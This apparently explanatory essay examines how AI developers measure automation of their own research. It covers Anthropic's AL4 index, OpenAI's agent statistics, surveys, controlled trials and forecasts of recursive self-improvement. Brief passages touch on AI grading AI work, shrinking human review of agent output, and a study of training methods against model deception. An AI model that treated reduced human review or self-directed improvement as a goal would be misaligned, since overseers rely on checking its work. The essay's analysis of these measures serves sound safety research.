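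### Counting items and counting hours

Suppose a team has ten work items in a week and Claude leads three of them. The AL4 share is 30% by count, but only 10% by time if those three items take 10 of the team's 100 hours.

Items that AI leads take few human hours partly because AI leads them, so weighting items by current human hours would make AI's share fall as AI got better at the work it already led. An alternative is to weight items by the hours they used to take. Suppose the three items Claude leads used to take 40 hours, while the other seven took 90 hours then and still do. By the old hours, Claude now leads 40 out of 130, or 31%.

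Counts have a different flaw, since they depend on how someone divides the work into items. If the team splits one of Claude's three items into four smaller ones, Claude leads six items out of 13, or 46%, though the work is the same. Epoch AI's rule is to split tasks whose parts AI would take over at different times. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means that the number of entries in a part of the catalogue does not reflect how much work is there.

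Weighting work by count or by old hours doesn't capture its importance, so a single total can't show whether Claude leads any decisions, such as which training recipe to scale up. Separate figures for each of the six categories, under both weightings, would be much more useful than one percentage.

### Sources of error

One Claude model gathers the evidence for the index and another grades it. This prevents a model from rating its own report, but two models from the same family may share blind spots. For instance, both might give Claude credit for a finished analysis and overlook the conversation in which a researcher told it what to look for. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

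Even modest grading errors could distort the index. If Claude led 20% of the work, and the grader recognised 90% of this but wrongly rated 10% of everything else as AL4, the index would be 26%, made up of 18% rated correctly and 8% rated wrongly.

The February figure limits how much of the rise such errors can explain. A grader that wrongly rated 10% of lower-level work as AL4 would have reported 10% in February even if Claude had led none of the work, but the reported figure was under 1%. Errors may be more common now, because much more of the work may fall just below AL4. But only a large change in the error rate could produce a 25-point rise, so most of the increase is probably real.

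A human check would take little work. Staff could rate a random 200 of the 15,000 tasks they had worked on, without seeing Claude's ratings. If they put 26% at AL4, the margin of sampling error would be about six points either way. Disagreements about particular tasks would show where the grader goes wrong. Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would have access comparable to that of its own employees.

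Giving evaluators access doesn't by itself let the public check their result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

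An index built from written records, such as Slack messages, will tend to miss judgements that researchers don't write down, like rejecting an idea while walking to lunch. This inflates AI's share. The index may also miss agents' work that went too smoothly for anyone to mention, which reduces AI's share. Owen's interviews suggest that the missing human judgements may be the more important omission, because planning took little dedicated time but mattered a great deal.

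Like any automation share, the index can also change because the set of work being rated changes. If the team in the example adds ten routine checks and Claude leads all of them, the team's AL4 share by count rises from 30% to 65%. Anthropic could guard against this by continuing to rate the July 2026 list alongside each new sample.

AL4 covers very different amounts of supervision. It includes work where an engineer reads every line an agent produces and sends it back twice, and work where the engineer only skims a summary before approving it. The share of work rated AL4 would be the same in both cases. Anthropic reports separately on its automated monitoring of agents, but that monitoring doesn't show how closely people examine the work they approve.

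### Extrapolating to full automation in 2027

Some forecasters already consider full automation of AI research in 2027 a serious possibility, though mostly on evidence other than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings would put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, less than a year away. He is more cautious himself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects it sooner.

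The index adds little support to such forecasts. Even if the February figure is exactly 1%, many curves pass through both that point and 26% in August, and they soon diverge after that.

| Curve through both readings | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line | 51% | 76% |
| Constant percentage growth | 676% | Over 17,000% |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 92% | 99.8% |
| S-curve that levels off at 50% | 49% | 50% |

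Constant percentage growth is the usual way to extrapolate computing power or the length of tasks that AI can do, because those quantities have no obvious upper limit. Applied to a share of work, the same method soon gives figures above 100%, which are impossible. An S-curve stays within the limit, but someone has to choose where it levels off. The last two rows fit the published readings equally well, but one gives near-total AL4 work by early 2027 and the other levels off at half. This difference comes entirely from an assumption about how much of the work will resist automation, which is what the forecast is meant to determine.

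More readings would help, particularly if the rise began to slow well below 100%. But even if the share at AL4 reached 100%, people would still be supervising every task. Full automation means AL5, and the AL5 share has been zero in every reading Anthropic has reported. There could be progress towards it within AL4 that doesn't change the ratings, for example if people had to correct their agents less often. The share at AL3 or above is already over 90%, so it can't rise much further, however much Claude improves.

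Extrapolating from the share of work at AL4 is a poor way to predict when the last stage will arrive, but that is not evidence that automation will be slow. A forecaster who expects it in 2027 can cite the capabilities of new models or how fast they are improving.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman had given September 2026 as a plausible date for this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that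 system would be able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

OpenAI's intern claim is about what a system can do, while Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude does. OpenAI's definition sets no required success rate or minimum share of the work, so a system could meet it by completing a few suitable tasks. The phrase "under human direction" could describe either AL3 or AL4. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

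OpenAI used Epoch AI's catalogue in a different way, sorting the tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) used by its coding agents into the catalogue's six categories. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output.

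This breakdown shows what the agents spend their tokens on. It doesn't measure AI's share of the work in each category, because people's work uses no agent tokens. Planning may also use few tokens even when an agent does it. An agent could choose a research direction in one paragraph and then write 10,000 lines of code to pursue it.

AI's share of the work can also be calculated from running time. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, which puts AI's share of the total working time at about 76%. This figure would be meaningful only if an hour of agent time were worth roughly an hour of a person's, and OpenAI gives no reason to think so. Its researchers often run several agents at once, and some agent time goes into attempts that fail.

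Whether the agents finish the tasks researchers give them is a more revealing measure. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

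That finding covers only the successes, so the rate of unaided success across all attempts is lower than it might suggest. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of this length and succeed at 60. More than 30 of those successes would have needed help, so the agents would have completed fewer than 30 of the 100 tasks alone. In a count of interventions, a one-line reminder also counts the same as a complete change of approach, and some interventions may have been unnecessary. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the results don't show how agents would perform on all the research at OpenAI.

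Some evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in a main internal channel for technical support, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over much of the routine troubleshooting.

An update in November gave a clearer figure for unaided work. Agents now finish 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), and they do so without human help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Results varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A task's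 length is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it, and a catalogue that separates kinds of work is more informative than a single time limit.

### Naam's case that the loop is weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's September data to argue that self-sustaining AI research is still a long way off. He notes that OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeed unaided 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and says July's results were similar to the average for January to July.

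Benchmarks give much longer times. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolates from another capability index and gets about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its GPT-6 Astra. Four hours is 16 times the figure from OpenAI's own research. Naam concedes that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for this to explain, and that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

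He is concerned about long chains of work. If an agent has an 86% chance of completing each short task, and a project needs ten of them in a row, it will finish the project unaided about 22% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never catches its own mistakes. Agents that test their work and try again would do better, so 22% is probably too low for tasks with a clear test of success. The problem is more worrying for decisions about research direction, where a mistake may not come to light for weeks.

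The 15-minute figure also depends heavily on the 80% standard. In November, agents succeeded unaided on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably a couple of hours. Also, nobody can usually intervene during a benchmark, whereas a busy researcher may interrupt an agent that would eventually have succeeded. Naam is right that benchmark times don't carry over to real research, but part of his sixteenfold gap comes from how OpenAI records success.

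The lack of improvement by July is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports rising success rates, but Naam's figure includes only successes without intervention, so both could be correct if many of the additional successes involved human help. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI reports that its staff handed over longer and more high-level tasks during the year.

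Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects rapid progress, but he argues that an intelligence explosion also requires each gain in capability to make the next one come faster. Suppose AI help raises a lab's progress from 10 points a year to 14, where it stays. The lab's models keep getting better, and AI may do more and more of the work, but there is no explosion unless progress keeps accelerating, to 20 points a year and then 28. In Naam's model, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, on Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay, lists among his main points that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating.

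METR's November assessment undercuts that last point, at least for Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it drew on unreleased models that Naam could not have seen. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The rate of improvement could still have roughly doubled in a single lasting increase, which is all that Naam's weaker claim requires. Anthropic or METR would have to measure the pace again over successive periods to tell whether it keeps climbing. A higher AL4 share would not settle this, because the share could rise to 100% in either case.

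## What researchers say about AI's part in their work

Anthropic and OpenAI both used AI systems to judge how much of the work AI had done. Asking the researchers is simpler. Surveys are inexpensive and can cover work that leaves no written record, such as thinking about which experiment to run. Chan and colleagues list regular staff surveys as their sixth metric, with separate answers for tasks such as coding, data analysis and reviewing AI output. Comparing teams' answers could also show whether AI helps safety researchers less than it helps the people who train new models. The main difficulty is that similar-sounding questions can get very different answers.

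### One week, three answers

Suppose a researcher who uses AI works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 hours on experiments that would take her 30 without it, and 15 hours on planning and meetings, where AI makes no difference. In the other five hours, she has an agent build interactive charts that would take her 55 hours by hand. She would never have built them by hand, because they add only as much to her project as five hours of her ordinary work.

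| Work | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Value, in hours of ordinary work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiments | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Planning and meetings | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Interactive charts | 5 | 55 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 50 |

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours with AI on tasks that would take 100 hours without it, and produces as much value as she would in 50 hours of ordinary work without AI. In a survey, she could truthfully say that AI saves her 10 hours on work she would have done anyway, that it lets her do her present tasks 2.5 times as fast, or that it lets her produce 1.25 times as much value.

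METR argues that value comes closest to measuring what matters for AI research, which is how much more each employee contributes to progress. It suspects that people often think of speed instead, which usually gives a higher number. But value can be higher than speed, for example if the charts show a fault that would have ruined a month of experiments. Value is also harder to estimate, since few people track what their work is worth.

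Whether AI could replace a junior researcher is yet another question, because it concerns what a model can do by itself. The researcher in the example could report any of the gains above and still answer no, because the AI needs her to choose the experiments.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey published in May 2026. Between February and April, 349 people responded, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Their median estimate was that AI made their work 3 times as fast.

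METR asked respondents in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI multiplied this value by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Someone who would have needed two months should also say that one month without AI would have produced half the value, but answers to the first and third questions did not match well. So even with careful wording, it is unclear whether the typical respondent believes AI increased the value of their work by 40% or 100%.

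The sample probably over-represents AI enthusiasts. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined, possibly because they knew about METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made its staff more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's.

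METR had reason to doubt some of the highest answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what agents could do seemed implausible. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was better described as one of speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

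METR also asked people what share of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, but METR considers this weak evidence because employers get most of the benefit of the tools. It suggests giving the choice real consequences in future by taking away some participants' access for a month. It also suggests asking employers what they would accept in return for losing the tools.

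The median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their predictions match their later answers.

### Anthropic's polls

In the March 2026 poll behind Anthropic's fourfold figure, research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models at all. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. This wording should exclude projects that exist only because of AI, but it may not exclude new tasks within an existing project. The researcher in the example could count her charts, since they belong to a project she was already doing. Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about these distinctions.

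By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the same result as working up to 12 times faster, which presents an average productivity figure as a maximum speed.

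| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | Median 3 times |
| METR, February–April 2026 | The same 349 | Value | Medians of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fewer than 20 staff | Productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview on projects of the usual kind | Median about 4 times |
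| Anthropic, October 2026 | Users of its most capable internal model | Productivity | Average about 12 times |

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into acceleration of the whole company. An average is also hard to compare with a median. If eight people answer 5 and two answer 40, the average is 12 but the median is 5. Anthropic calls the March result a median, but Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which gives the February figures, calls it a geometric mean, a kind of average that reduces the influence of very high answers.

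The rise in Anthropic's figures is better evidence than their size. Bias alone could explain the rise from about 2 in February to 12 in October only if staff were exaggerating about six times as much as before. Some of the rise could still come from changes in who was asked and what they were asked. Chan and colleagues also note that enthusiasm for a new tool can inflate estimates, while people who have grown used to AI may expect more of it and report less.

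### Could AI replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has also asked staff whether its models could do a whole job. Chan and colleagues note that the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports staff answers on whether the model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". When Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview, four respondents gave it a 50% chance of qualifying for such a role after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to Todd, nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that support for Mythos would drop if the respondents discussed the question further.

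This is a reasonable question for a safety threshold, since a clear yes would mean AI could take over a whole position. But it tracks gradual change poorly, because a model that can do half of a junior researcher's tasks gets the same "no" as one that can do 90%.

Small samples make the answers even less reliable. The surveys in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one person accounted for more than 5% of the result. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of a similar survey on how staff used the company's models. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but based this on other evidence.

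### What a fourfold gain would imply

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, works out what the March figure would imply if it were literally true. He imagines that Anthropic's technical staff give up AI but work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. If Anthropic would be equally happy with that arrangement and its present one, AI is giving it a fourfold "serial labour acceleration", which is a form of uplift despite its name.

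Research would speed up by less than four times because it also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula is

speed of research = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is the speed-up in labour and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. If *L* is 4 and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.14 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which he assumes continue to grow at the old rate. Overall progress is then (2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3, or about 1.76 times as fast. To double it, *L* would have to be about 5.3.

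A true fourfold gain would therefore put Anthropic close to the doubling of progress that its safety policy treats as a threshold. Greenblatt says that if he believed the figure, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3, but he thinks the figure is very unlikely to be right. He guessed, with low confidence, that *L* was about 1.55, which would make overall progress 1.18 times as fast. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, he estimated that engineering work had sped up by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and later by a factor of about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

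Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives a far less worrying estimate. Greenblatt quotes its claim that doubling overall progress in this way would need uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift is 4-fold, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold speed-up in labour would make progress 5.4 times as fast, though he trusts the formula only for speed-ups below about 30-fold.

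One possible source of the disagreement is the exponent on labour, which represents how much research depends on people's work relative to computing power. Greenblatt also finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table keeps his other assumptions and varies the exponents, which always add up to 1.

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress if *L* is 4 | *L* needed to double progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
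| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7 |

An exponent of 0.25 would justify Anthropic's estimate but is just below Greenblatt's range. If the exponent were 0.55, Anthropic would have to believe research accounts for only about 15% of AI progress instead of two-thirds. Greenblatt understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require labour to be sped up by around 8 times, which is also much closer to his figure than to 40.

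Anthropic and Greenblatt may also mean different things by uplift. Suppose Anthropic privately agrees with Greenblatt that the true speed-up in labour was about 1.55, a gain of 55%. Doubling progress takes a speed-up of 5.3, a gain of 430%, which is about eight times as large and so nearly the order of magnitude in the system card. If so, they agree about progress, and the fourfold poll result measures something other than *L*. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the model it used to convert uplift into progress.

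The October polls allow a rough check. If staff worked 12 times as fast in Greenblatt's sense, his formula implies that Anthropic's models were improving almost three times as fast as they would without AI. METR estimated the company's acceleration at 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, though it was comparing with a period when staff already had some help from AI. With an exponent of 0.25, the same 12 would give about 1.6, which is within METR's range. Either labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks or the polls overstate the gain, and the second is more likely given how casually staff answered. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat.

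To improve surveys, METR recommends using larger samples and asking managers or people who study productivity about value. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions of uplift than from a representative sample, and he would prefer that an outside group run the survey. These changes could reduce confusion, but managers may know little about daily work, and people interested in forecasting AI may have stronger views than their colleagues.

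### Tracking time instead of asking

Chan and colleagues' eighth metric replaces memory with software that records how researchers spend their time. An AI system would look at what is on a researcher's screen and assign it to a category. Eight of their suggested categories cover ordinary research:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments
- running and monitoring them
- analysing results
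- reading papers
- designing systems
- meetings
- setting up infrastructure and tools

Three more categories cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing their output, and debugging their behaviour or output. The company would track the mean and median share of time spent in each category.

Chan and colleagues would regard a shift in researchers' time from ordinary research to work with AI as strong evidence of automation. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 2 reviewing AI output, and now spends 5 coding and 12 reviewing. She has largely moved from doing the work to checking it, which a count of AI-written code would not show.

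Review hours also help measure oversight, but only when compared with the amount of work to review. If a researcher's review time rises sixfold while AI output rises twentyfold, each piece gets less than a third of the attention it did before. If her review time later drops, the agents could be making fewer mistakes, or she could have stopped checking for them.

How staff spend their time can also change for reasons other than automation. For example, a company that changes its priorities may have them monitor more training runs. Software that tracks screen activity misses thinking done away from the desk, and an hour of checking unfamiliar code may take more mental effort than an hour of writing code.

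Time per task is also harder to measure when developers work with several agents at once. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR as calling its own measurements unreliable for these developers. In an exploratory analysis of agent transcripts, METR (2026) added up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, however many sessions were open, to avoid double counting. This method can miss much of the time spent reviewing, because someone who reads an agent's work for half an hour without typing may add nothing to the total.

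Tracking alone doesn't measure uplift. For the researcher with the charts, it would record 40 hours and how she divided them. Someone would still have to estimate that her tasks would have taken 100 hours by hand, and judge what the charts were worth.

Software that reads a screen can also read personal messages, which is a considerable privacy risk. Detailed results could also reveal a company's research priorities or weaknesses. Using broad categories and reporting only team totals would reduce both risks but hide differences between kinds of work.

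None of the 11 categories covers choosing which model variants to keep. If a team took ten minutes to decide to discard a checkpoint, the software would probably record a meeting, whether the team compared the candidates itself or accepted an AI system's ranking.

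## Experiments that compare AI, people and both together

Researchers can have people do comparable tasks with and without AI, rather than estimate how work would have gone without it. Giving some tasks to AI alone also shows how much the people add. Chan and colleagues propose this three-way comparison as their second metric. Their first, which is simpler, is AI's scores on tests of research skills, such as replicating a paper or picking an idea to test.

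Suppose people alone complete 50 out of 100 research tasks, AI alone completes 60, and people with AI complete 75. AI gives people an uplift of 1.5 (75 divided by 50), and people add 15 tasks to what AI could do alone. The meaning of those 15 extra tasks depends on how people and AI worked together, which Chan and colleagues want experimenters to specify in advance. If people mostly reviewed the AI's work, their oversight is still improving it, but if people and AI divided up the tasks, the result isn't evidence about oversight.

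These numbers don't measure the share of work that labs have automated. AI can complete 60 of the tasks, but a lab might give it none of them because of cost, security or habit. The results also depend on which tasks the experimenters choose. Chan and colleagues note that well-defined tasks favour AI alone, while long, ambiguous ones favour collaboration, so the same model could seem able to replace people in one experiment but need their help in another. The results depend on the skill of the human participants too, and because skilled participants are expensive, most experiments compare only two of the three groups.

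### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known trial compared people with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

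To avoid the problems of counting code or pull requests, Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to a condition, and then measured how long it took.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected a 24% reduction in time, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a 39% cut, and outside machine learning specialists 38%.

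The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the developers' limited experience with AI tools, and found evidence for five. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The slowdown is now out of date, because it was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, which have since improved greatly. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust self-reported uplift.

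METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

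Both of the later intervals include zero, so they are consistent with AI making no difference. METR doesn't take these results at face value, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

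Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. This is plausible, since one participant described avoiding exactly this kind of task.

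METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Time records were unreliable for people running several agents at once. METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than the estimates suggest, but the data are very weak evidence of how much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which analyses METR's measurements of AI, leaves this trial out for similar reasons.

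Each obvious fix has a drawback. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would make developers less likely to withhold tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent them from choosing, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay. The problem will probably get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up.

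### Making training code faster

Comparing AI alone with people is easier, since one set of human results can be reused for many models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

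This does not make Claude 13 times as good as a person, because the human figure is what someone can achieve in a working day, and a person with a month might get much further. Large multiples can also exaggerate the later gains. If the original code took 520 seconds to run, a fourfold speed-up would save 390 seconds, and a 52-fold speed-up would save only another 120. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs would not speed up this much.

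The trend is more informative than the size of the speedup. In less than a year, Claude went from achieving less on this task than a researcher does in a day to achieving far more. The task suits an agent unusually well because the agent can time the code after every change and see immediately whether it helped.

### Research problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that make a model behave better, a problem that needed more original thought. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and making claims that a source does not support. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, and used each one to train a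 small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

Each benchmark measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance the method had closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero, so agents could not succeed by improving performance on only one. The program also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

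For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so these methods evidently worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising for.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the human researchers could not see a score and try again, and the agents had about 150 scored attempts per behaviour, compared with about four human ideas.

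The best of 150 noisy scores will also tend to be too high. If every method really closed 20% of the gap, and measurement errors had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the top score would be about 28%. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. One round of revision might have changed that result for some of the three. Chen and colleagues do not consider the experiment a direct comparison, and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

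Another part of their study comes closer to comparing mixed teams with AI alone. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. All the agents could improve their methods and abandon ideas that failed. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, so when agents can use a score to guide their search, it may matter little whether a person or an AI picks the starting point. But all the agents had read the same human research, so the result does not show that they could do without human ideas altogether.

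In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten behaviours in the study, so the scores do not show that Sonnet 5 had nearly matched Anthropic's full safety training.

Anthropic had reported an even larger advantage in April. It asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between a known floor and ceiling in performance they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as many hours in total. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score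 it. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the newest of these comparisons, compared 20 models with 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People and models had the same opportunity to learn from their results. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent implemented every experiment so that participants' coding skill would not affect the comparison. There were eight tasks, and each attempt at a task could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

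The main measure is how much computing a participant needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its cost per attempt was roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average. The comparison is demanding for the models because it uses the best expert attempt on each task.

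The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how quickly the models reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. These findings are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows down. For example, if an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours raising a score by 5%, a slightly better experimenter could reach the expert's final score in 20 hours and finish only a little higher. The multiplier would be 2, although the final results would be almost the same.

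When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, its median date for AI that far surpasses people moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that eight test problems represent the work of a frontier lab. They chose the problems themselves and deliberately made the tasks easy to check, with quick feedback. Their results are therefore good evidence that AI can plan experiments towards a fixed target, but little evidence of whether it can choose a worthwhile one.

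### Choosing the next step

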